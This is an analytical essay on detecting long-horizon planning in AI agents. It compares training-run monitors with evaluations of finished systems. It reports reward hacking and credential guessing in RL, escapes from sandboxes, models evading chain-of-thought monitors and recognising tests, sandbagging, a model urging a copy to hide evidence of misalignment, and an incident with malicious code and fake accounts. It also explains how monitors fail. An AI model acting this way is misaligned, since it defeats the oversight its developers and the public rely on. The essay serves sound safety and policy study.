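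Some monitors act during the rollout. After its models gained unauthorised access to real systems in the summer of 2026, Anthropic built a classifier for evaluations that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It then adapted the classifier for high-risk RL environments. OpenAI has a monitor that covers all tool use by Astra models and pages staff, who can stop the work. The company later added Control Room, a central system that can stop tasks itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

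### What would count as initiative

A monitor could look for four signs that an agent is acting without instructions. The table gives an invented example of each for the booking agent, and a real one from Anthropic's system card.

| Sign | Booking agent | Recorded case | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps outside the task | Starts advertising the firm | Looked for hidden tests outside the task's materials | The task was vague |
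| Access it doesn't need | Gives itself an administrator account | Tried to launch another agent with permission checks off | It was debugging a tool |
| Preparing for later episodes | Leaves itself a login for the next job | Saved a script for working around future outages of a safety check | It was keeping useful notes |
| Working around a block | Uses another bank's account after a refusal | Guessed passwords at a login screen | No permitted solution existed |

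The hidden-test and password cases come from RL. The other two come from Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use of the model, where such behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. It found no long-horizon deception or evasion of oversight. These agents took initiative in choosing how to pursue goals that others had set.

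The saved script is the example most relevant to long-term planning, because it would have weakened a safeguard in later sessions. A near-final version of the model wrote it before release. But this is a single case, and writing the script did not require a long plan.

In ordinary RL, preparation for later episodes would be an especially informative sign of long-horizon planning. Each rollout normally starts in a fresh environment and earns nothing after it ends, so leaving a note for a future episode brings no reward. An agent that often left such notes would be working for something beyond the horizon its developers set. The notes would be much weaker evidence if the developers had given the agent a permanent memory and rewarded its use. A simple program could do some of the checking by listing files and accounts left over from a rollout that the task didn't call for.

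### What the reviews have found

Anthropic compared the share of rollouts its classifiers flagged in Mythos 5.1's training with the share for models released since Claude Opus 4.6:

| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, in coding environments | About 0.06% | 0.12–0.44% |
| False report of its own work, in shared environments | 0.18% | 0.16–0.59% |
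| Misuse of credentials, in a fixed set of older environments | None | Below 0.01% |

Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the monitor flagged attempts in roughly 20–28% of each model's rollouts, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The rates depend heavily on the tasks. Mythos 5.1 never misused credentials in the older environments, but the classifier flagged credential misuse in 0.43% of rollouts across its whole training mix, including attempts that the model abandoned. A regulator could form a very different impression depending on which of these two figures they received.

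People found the most serious problem by reading transcripts. Some computer-use tasks began at a login screen, but the prompt gave no suitable password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords such as "admin123", or for creating new access keys to get past the screen. Anthropic had checked these environments beforehand, but the older models it used were not capable enough to find some of the tricks.

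Anthropic then tested the behaviour in environments that did not have this fault. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every attempt and did something more extreme, such as tampering with the environment, in about 20% of them. A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded hacking or made it possible, and Anthropic removed them from future runs.

All the other Claude models in the test also guessed credentials every time, so the result shows a widespread habit but doesn't show that this run created it. To find out, Anthropic would have had to give the same test to a checkpoint from before the model practised the faulty tasks.

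### When the verdict becomes part of the reward

Lowering a model's reward whenever a monitor flags bad behaviour in its reasoning can encourage the model to hide its reward hacking, according to Fu and colleagues' summary of a result from Baker and colleagues. The penalty falls only on the cheating that the monitor notices, so a rollout that cheats without revealing it still earns the full reward, and training makes such rollouts more common.

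*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives an example from coding tasks. When a judge model supervised training, 29% of cheating solutions had a block of explanation after the code and 21% printed labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each in runs without the judge. Cheating solutions with these features were slightly more likely to fool the judge. The link was very weak for one such feature, a printed message that all tests had passed (correlation −0.035), so that message alone explains few of the judge's mistakes.

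Penalties can still be useful. In the same experiments, more accurate monitors led to less reward hacking. With idealised monitors, greater accuracy also improved the model's performance after training, but realistic monitors did worse than that trend predicted, probably because they make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly and the model can learn to exploit them.

A developer can also train on reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning traces to the reward function. The same error had affected two earlier models before anyone noticed. Before relying on a model's reasoning, an inspector would therefore need to check the reward code for any score that depended on that text.

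Repairing a faulty environment is safer than penalising individual rollouts, because it removes the reward for cheating, including cheating the monitor would have missed. Some pressure to hide may remain, because a developer who keeps adjusting a run until the monitor stops flagging it could end up with a model that cheats undetected. This would presumably happen much more slowly than with a penalty on every rollout.

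### How much the reasoning reveals

An agent's actions often leave its purpose unclear. If the booking agent copies the customer database to a second server, it may be making a backup or preparing to keep working after someone shuts it down, and its reasoning might show which. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside analysis, said the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

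A model's reasoning text is becoming a less reliable source. In earlier tests, OpenAI found that models had too little control over this text for that control to be a major risk to monitoring. Newer models have much more. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often models followed instructions to change some property of their reasoning when it was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking did so in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra also sometimes wrote much less when it had information that someone was monitoring its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only commands and no reasoning.

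thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

OpenAI based its findings about GPT-6 Astra largely on tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so the findings show what the model can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Fu and colleagues cite similar earlier evidence from Emmons and colleagues, who found that models find it harder to evade a monitor when they need to work something out in their written reasoning.

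If this pattern holds, a monitor is more likely to catch a complicated plan than a simple one. An agent that has to coordinate several hundred steps probably needs to write down much of its plan, but one that keeps a password in case it becomes useful may not need to write down why.

A model's reasoning can also omit something that influences it. Digital Applied (2026), summarising an Anthropic system card from June, reports that in coding environments where the risk of exploiting the grader was high, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% actively exploited it. Activations can help a monitor find such cases. *White-Box Interpretability* describes how Anthropic searched Mythos Preview's RL transcripts for the strongest 1% of activations of particular features and found episodes of manipulation and bypassing security.

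### Training a model to keep its reasoning readable

Fu and colleagues tried to make models' reasoning more informative. They built pairs of tasks that were identical except for one addition, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to lie, and trained models to describe how the addition influenced them. In two of their three methods, the model learned from a copy of itself that had received private guidance on what to describe. The third method used RL, with rewards from judges that read the reasoning and the answer. All three methods generally improved the scores.

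They also showed that a common way of scoring such monitors can be too generous. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 40% of attempts when the prompt suggests it and in 20% when the prompt doesn't. At least half of the wrong answers after a suggestion must then be due to the suggestion:

R = (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.5

Now suppose the suggestion caused half of the cases where the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it, and the monitor reports an influence in 60% of those cases. Nobody can tell which of the answers the model would have given anyway, so the share of caused answers that the monitor caught could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. The upper limit, which the common score reports, assumes that the detections overlap with the caused answers as much as possible, and it is 100% because 0.6 / 0.5 is more than 1. The lower limit assumes that they overlap as little as possible,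 which gives (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 20%.

The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions. On one kind of task, training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, raised the score based on the upper limit by 12.45 points but lowered the score based on the lower limit by 6.22. A regulator who accepts a developer's figure for how well the developer can monitor a model should therefore ask for both scores.

These experiments show that a model can learn to mention a hint in its prompt, but not that it would reveal a plan it had formed itself, particularly if doing so would lose it a reward. In August 2026, OpenAI gave the wider problem of monitoring its models as one reason for pausing some model development, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

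### Too many flags, and too much ordinary planning

Even a very accurate monitor would raise many false alarms in a run like Beam's, which produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless rollout in 1,000, and one rollout in 100,000 contains a real attempt to gain lasting access to a system. The monitor would raise about 100,000 false flags and at most 1,000 true ones, so about 99% of its flags would be false. Spending ten minutes checking each flag would take about 105 people working 40 hours a week for the whole run.

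A second, more careful monitor could reduce the number of flags that people have to check. If it removed 99% of the false flags and 10% of the true ones, about 1,000 false and 900 true flags would remain, which a small team could review. But two language models will often flag the same harmless rollouts, so the second monitor would probably remove fewer false flags than this. Monitors can also be biased towards related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 judged transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

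Reading a random sample of rollouts is enough to find common behaviours but not rare ones. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 2,000 cases of a behaviour that occurs in 20% of rollouts, but it would have only about a 10% chance of containing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

Ordinary good planning causes a different kind of false alarm. On its first day, a competent booking agent might read about time zones, ask for access to the calendar service and leave notes for later. A monitor told to flag "preparing for the future" or "acquiring access" would flag all of this. Narrower questions should work better, such as whether the agent had permission, whether the step helped with the assigned task, and whether the agent's final report mentioned it. Even these can be hard to answer, and Anthropic says its classifiers often have trouble determining whether an action in a complex computer-use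 task counts as a hack.

### Testing checkpoints

A developer that gives the same tests to a series of checkpoints can see roughly when a tendency appeared, then check the training records for what changed in that period. Testing only the finished model would reveal the tendency, but not whether it came from pretraining, one set of RL tasks or the last few days of training. Reflection changed Beam's mixture of tasks five times, so if a tendency appeared soon after one of these changes, the company would have reason to suspect the new tasks.

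Anthropic studied the effects of reward hacking by training a model on 80 real RL environments that were open to cheating, then testing it on simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic concluded that substantial reward hacking in training can lead models to take long sequences of potentially harmful actions to complete a task. This is the strongest evidence here that monitoring for dangerous persistence should include small acts of cheating.

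Rollouts can provide a similar timeline without extra tests. Anthropic divided Mythos 5.1's RL into six equal parts and measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned a grader when the prompt had not. At the start, this happened in most of the longer rollouts on agentic coding tasks, and the rate stayed roughly constant throughout RL. Someone who examined only the finished model might have attributed this habit to RL, although it was already common when RL began.

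A timeline can be misleading if the mix of tasks changes during training. Suppose a model mentions a grader in 60% of long rollouts and 20% of short ones, and the share of long rollouts grows from 30% to 70%. The overall rate rises from 32% to 48%, although the model's behaviour on each kind of task hasn't changed. Anthropic avoided this by measuring long and short rollouts separately. Giving every checkpoint the same tests solves the problem more completely.

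A series can also show when the tests become less trustworthy. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's finding that the model's internal signs of recognising artificial scenarios grew stronger during training. If misbehaviour in tests falls while such signs grow, the model may have improved, or it may have become better at noticing tests. A monitor could compare the tests with ordinary rollouts from the same period to help decide which explanation is right.

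Detecting small changes in behaviour takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 2% in how often a behaviour occurs between two checkpoints, a developer would need about 2,300 attempts at each. If every attempt took six hours, that would be 13,800 hours of agent work per checkpoint. A company with Reflection's capacity, about 110,000 simultaneous rollouts, could run the attempts for one checkpoint in six hours using about 2% of that capacity. An outside tester probably couldn't run that many.

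The tests may be harder to design than to fund. Anthropic acknowledges that its main automated audit, in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios, covers very long tasks only thinly. Its three RL classifiers check for cheating, lying and misused credentials, but none measures how far ahead the model plans. Cancelling long tasks halfway through would test persistence more directly. If later checkpoints kept working after cancellation more often than earlier ones, the developer would have a reason to stop and investigate before the run finished.

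## Comparison with evaluations and audits of finished systems

Anyone who can use a finished model can test it, which makes testing much easier to arrange than monitoring a training run. A tester can give the model long tasks, leave it running in a simulation, read the logs of its real use or inspect the software around it. These methods measure what a system does and how well, but they don't directly measure what its developer rewarded or how far ahead the system was planning when it acted.

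### How METR measures a time horizon

The research group METR produces the best-known figures for how long a task an AI agent can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

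METR then has an agent attempt each task about six times and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. It summarises the results with a curve, which METR (2026) set out in a March analysis of its own method:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the length of the task, and e is about 2.718. The numbers h and β differ from model to model, and METR chooses the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the horizon for 80% success:

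80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the curve predicts a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on 12-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes, so an agent with a headline horizon of 12 hours may be dependable only on tasks of up to about an hour.

The fit gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 has the influence of four unrelated tasks. Because the curve has only two parameters, a model that improves at very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January.

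The horizon averages over large differences between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Its time horizon is therefore better evidence of planning than running time would be. But a final pass or fail doesn't show whether the agent planned its repairs or only reacted to each fault.

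### Why the 2026 figures are so uncertain

METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few failures left with which to set an upper limit. The estimate also moves with the analysis:

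| Change to METR's analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Using only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Counting the short tasks as successes lowers the model's horizon by a quarter, even though it credits the model with successes it didn't achieve. The model occasionally failed at very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises the success rate it predicts for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles. The horizon falls for private tasks almost entirely because the model did very well on a few published research tasks. METR thinks those results were legitimate, so the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the horizon.

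The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Since May 2026, it has warned that its collection of tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Cheating adds a larger uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. If METR counts such attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A law that set a limit at, say, 24 hours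 would permit or prohibit the same model depending on how the cheating was scored.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

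The weakness matters for long-horizon planning because someone planning a year's work must decide which results are worth pursuing long before a test can confirm the choice. A time horizon measured on automatically graded tasks therefore probably overstates how well an agent would plan an open-ended project. But it could understate the agent's ability to carry out a harmful plan with a clear criterion of success, such as keeping access to a server.

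### Running a simulated business

A simulation can follow one agent through a long series of connected decisions. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, finds suppliers by email, orders stock and sets prices. A run can use more than 20 million tokens, far more than the models could take in at once, so the agent has to keep notes. Its score is what the business is worth at the end.

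Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the human in the comparison, but every model tested failed in some runs. Some agents forgot orders or assumed that deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, and some then fell into long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. The failures had no clear connection with when the agent's context window filled up. Those models are old now, but the experiment shows how much the same agent's performance can vary when small mistakes accumulate over months, which a collection of separate tasks can miss.

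The final balance is still an indirect measure of planning, since an agent that reorders whenever a shelf is empty may do well without looking ahead. A tester could tell such an agent from one that plans by announcing on day 10 that there will be a festival on day 60, and checking whether the agent orders extra stock before it starts. The tester would also have to vary the date, because an agent might have learned to buy more whenever it reads about a festival.

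### Records of real use

Developers can also examine what agents do in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's researchers' tasks unaided. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

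In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses these records to dispute the benchmark figures. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for vague requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Much of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast. A tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to factors of about four and three. The rest could reflect messier work and stricter standards of success, since METR has found that agents do worse when people judge their work as a whole. Naam has good reason to warn against reading a benchmark horizon as a forecast of useful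 work. But the records don't show that the benchmark measures nothing, and the success rates in them roughly doubled in seven months.

Incident reports can reveal behaviour that a tester wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. A set of separate software tasks would probably not have exposed this, because the behaviour requires a second copy and something to conceal.

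Outsiders depend on the developer for such records. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company's redactions removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and warned the public not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight.

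An auditor can examine some aspects of autonomy without running the agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the orchestration code, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls when it acts. It grades the code on impact (what the agent can affect) and oversight (how far people can supervise it), and demonstrates the method on AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

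For the booking agent, the code would show whether it can send payments, whether a person has to approve them, and whether it can keep running after the firm's staff go home. Inspecting the code is safe and takes little work, and the agent can't change its behavior to pass the inspection because it isn't running. But the code shows only what the developer lets the agent do, and the same code could surround a model that plans months ahead or one that can't keep track of two orders.

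### Whether capable models can still be tested

Evidence from late 2026 partly supports Cohen and colleagues' argument that a capable planner would recognise a safe test and behave well in it. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. The older model already recognised many tests, sometimes without writing that it had, so counting written remarks about being tested gives only a minimum for how often a model recognises a test.

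thezvi infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. The finding doesn't go that far. More frequent signs of awareness don't amount to constant awareness, and a model that recognises a test may behave as it would anywhere else. The finding does make a clean result less informative. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 representative tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations, because 3/1,000 = 0.003. If it recognised 900 of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 100 of them were informative, and the limit rises to 3%. The tester doesn't know which 100.

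An incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, shows the opposite problem. In July 2026 the institute ran a cybersecurity test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October the institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and reported that no harm had resulted.

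This is a mild example of the danger that Cohen and colleagues saw in realistic tests. It also shows that tests of capable models can still produce alarming results. The institute saw fake accounts back up a malicious contribution, which takes several coordinated steps towards one end. But this doesn't reveal a goal beyond the test, because the attack could have been a means of completing it.

The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So a lack of information about the victim can't fully explain the attack, though the model may not have believed what it was told. The mismatch between its answers and its behaviour also shows why interviewing a model is a poor substitute for testing what it does.

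Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate may not mean that they had improved. Comparing checkpoints from their training might help settle this.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed things fairly overtly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these tendencies, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a pre-release test can't determine whether this has happened, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

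This inference has an obvious weakness, since a model could be careless about small offences but careful about large ones. But METR's conclusion about access is well founded. Evaluators need information about training to determine whether a developer penalised a model for revealing its intentions, because the finished model's good behaviour looks much the same either way.

Models can also distort tests of their ability. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and describes work on monitors that catch deliberate underperformance and cheating. Holding back would shorten a model's measured time horizon, while undetected cheating would lengthen it. A model could do either without a long-term plan, but a long-term planner would have the most to gain from appearing weak.

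The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than Cohen and colleagues make. Clean test results are becoming less reassuring as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. But nobody has shown that a valid test is impossible, and today's models keep failing tests that a careful long-term planner would pass.

### What only finished-system methods catch

A training record does not cover what customers later connect to the model, such as a bank account, a permanent memory or a team of other agents. The surrounding software also matters, so before a full evaluation METR tries a model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses the software that will run it, which might be a simple loop or a commercial coding tool. The measured horizon applies to the model and that software together, and a customer with better software might get a longer one.

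More computation at the time of use can have the same effect, as Osogami argued about software that searches through many plans. An evaluator can measure this by repeating a test with larger computing budgets. If an agent completes a four-day job when given ten times the usual number of tokens, the test would clearly show an ability that would have been hard to predict from the agent's training records.

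Groups of agents can also do things that a single copy rarely does. Osogami cites work in which language models reached better solutions by debating one another than any reached alone. Even when copies don't cooperate, running more of them makes rare behavior more likely to occur. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous shortcut during a job, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies finds it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. An evaluator who tested a single copy a few times would probably miss this behavior, while deployment logs would cover all 100 copies.

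Memory is the hardest addition to test because it keeps growing. A tester normally starts with a fresh copy of the booking agent, but after a year of use, a firm's copy contains a year of notes about its customers, passwords and past disputes. An auditor would need to test a copy that included those notes, and repeat the test periodically.

### What only training monitoring catches

Evaluators can test a model only if they know it exists. A developer that conceals a training run will not submit the resulting model for evaluation, but workload classifiers or power measurements might reveal the run while it is still in progress.

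Models that a company trains openly but never sells are a more common case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that METR learned about during its assessment. Their training runs ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. Anthropic's staff were using such models for research, so the models could affect the world without reaching a customer. METR could study their effects because Anthropic gave it access. A rule that required testing only before a public release would not have covered them.

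METR's findings at Anthropic also show a limit of counting compute. Scores on the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. A monitor that recorded only the size of each run would have missed this acceleration, while one that could read the training records or compare checkpoints might have detected it.

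Training monitoring can also leave a developer more choices, because it can raise an alarm before the model is finished:

| | Monitoring of training | Tests and audits of finished systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor observes | Reward code and records, chip signals, activations, rollouts | Task results, logs, incidents, the code around the model |
| When | Before and during the run | After the run, often once staff already use the model |
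| Who can do it | The developer; providers and inspectors for chips and declared records | The developer, outside testers, operators and regulators |
| Access needed | Hardware, training records or weights | Use of the model; logs, code and raw reasoning for a fuller audit |
| Typical false alarm | An ordinary commercial run on long tasks | Cheating that inflates a measured ability |
| Typical miss | Planning that comes from later tools, memory or search | Good behaviour by a model that recognised the test |
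| Options after a positive result | Stop the run, change the rewards, return to an earlier checkpoint | Withhold or withdraw the model, remove tools, add supervision |

Timing matters most for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it after a bad result. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can warn them about a bad result but can't recall the model. Timing also matters for models that stay on a company's servers, because a careful evaluation takes time and the company may already be using the model. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement, and OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before releasing it.

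### What European law covers

The European Union's rules combine elements of both approaches. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lists long-horizon planning, forecasting and strategising among the capabilities developers should consider when looking for sources of serious risk. Planning is one warning factor among many, including acting autonomously, using tools and evading human oversight. The Code sets no maximum plan length for an acceptable model and no standard test for measuring plan length.

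Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the market under the AI Act. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can request documents from a provider and ask for access to a model through its API or other technical means, including source code.

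Access through the interface would allow the kinds of tests that METR runs. Source code might be more useful for finding planners if it included the training code and the Commission could confirm that it was genuine.

### Warning signs in behaviour

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a system that relies on behaviour alone. The institute borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It defines indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest people are losing control of an AI system, and then looks for documented cases, called indications. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour.

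The warning level then depends mostly on where the behaviour has appeared:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Cases only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated cases in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
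| 5 | Controls have failed and corrections don't work |

A government could apply this scale using published research and incident reports, without access to anyone's training records. The scale also focuses on conduct that matters, so an agent that plans a year of deliveries would set off none of the indicators, even though it might exceed any limit on planning. Self-preservation and acquiring resources are close to what Cohen and colleagues expect from a dangerous planner, and the definition of scheming includes planning to evade oversight or to preserve a goal through updates.

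The scale's drawback is that it rises only as incidents accumulate. A planner that waited for a good opportunity would leave it at zero, and evidence of strategic concealment, the most characteristic sign of such an agent, doesn't appear until level 4. Dangerous behaviour by an unreleased model could stay at level 1 or 2, however capable the model was, because it would occur only in the developer's own tests. The incident at the UK AI Security Institute also fits the levels badly, because it took place in a controlled evaluation but involved a real software project and maintainer.

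Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite cases of all seven indicators, from both experiments and products in use. The indicators are common enough that a regulator would need to decide which systems to examine first, and training records could help. If two models had each tried once to avoid being shut down, the regulator should first examine the one whose developer had rewarded it for finishing week-long tasks and withheld reward when someone interrupted them.
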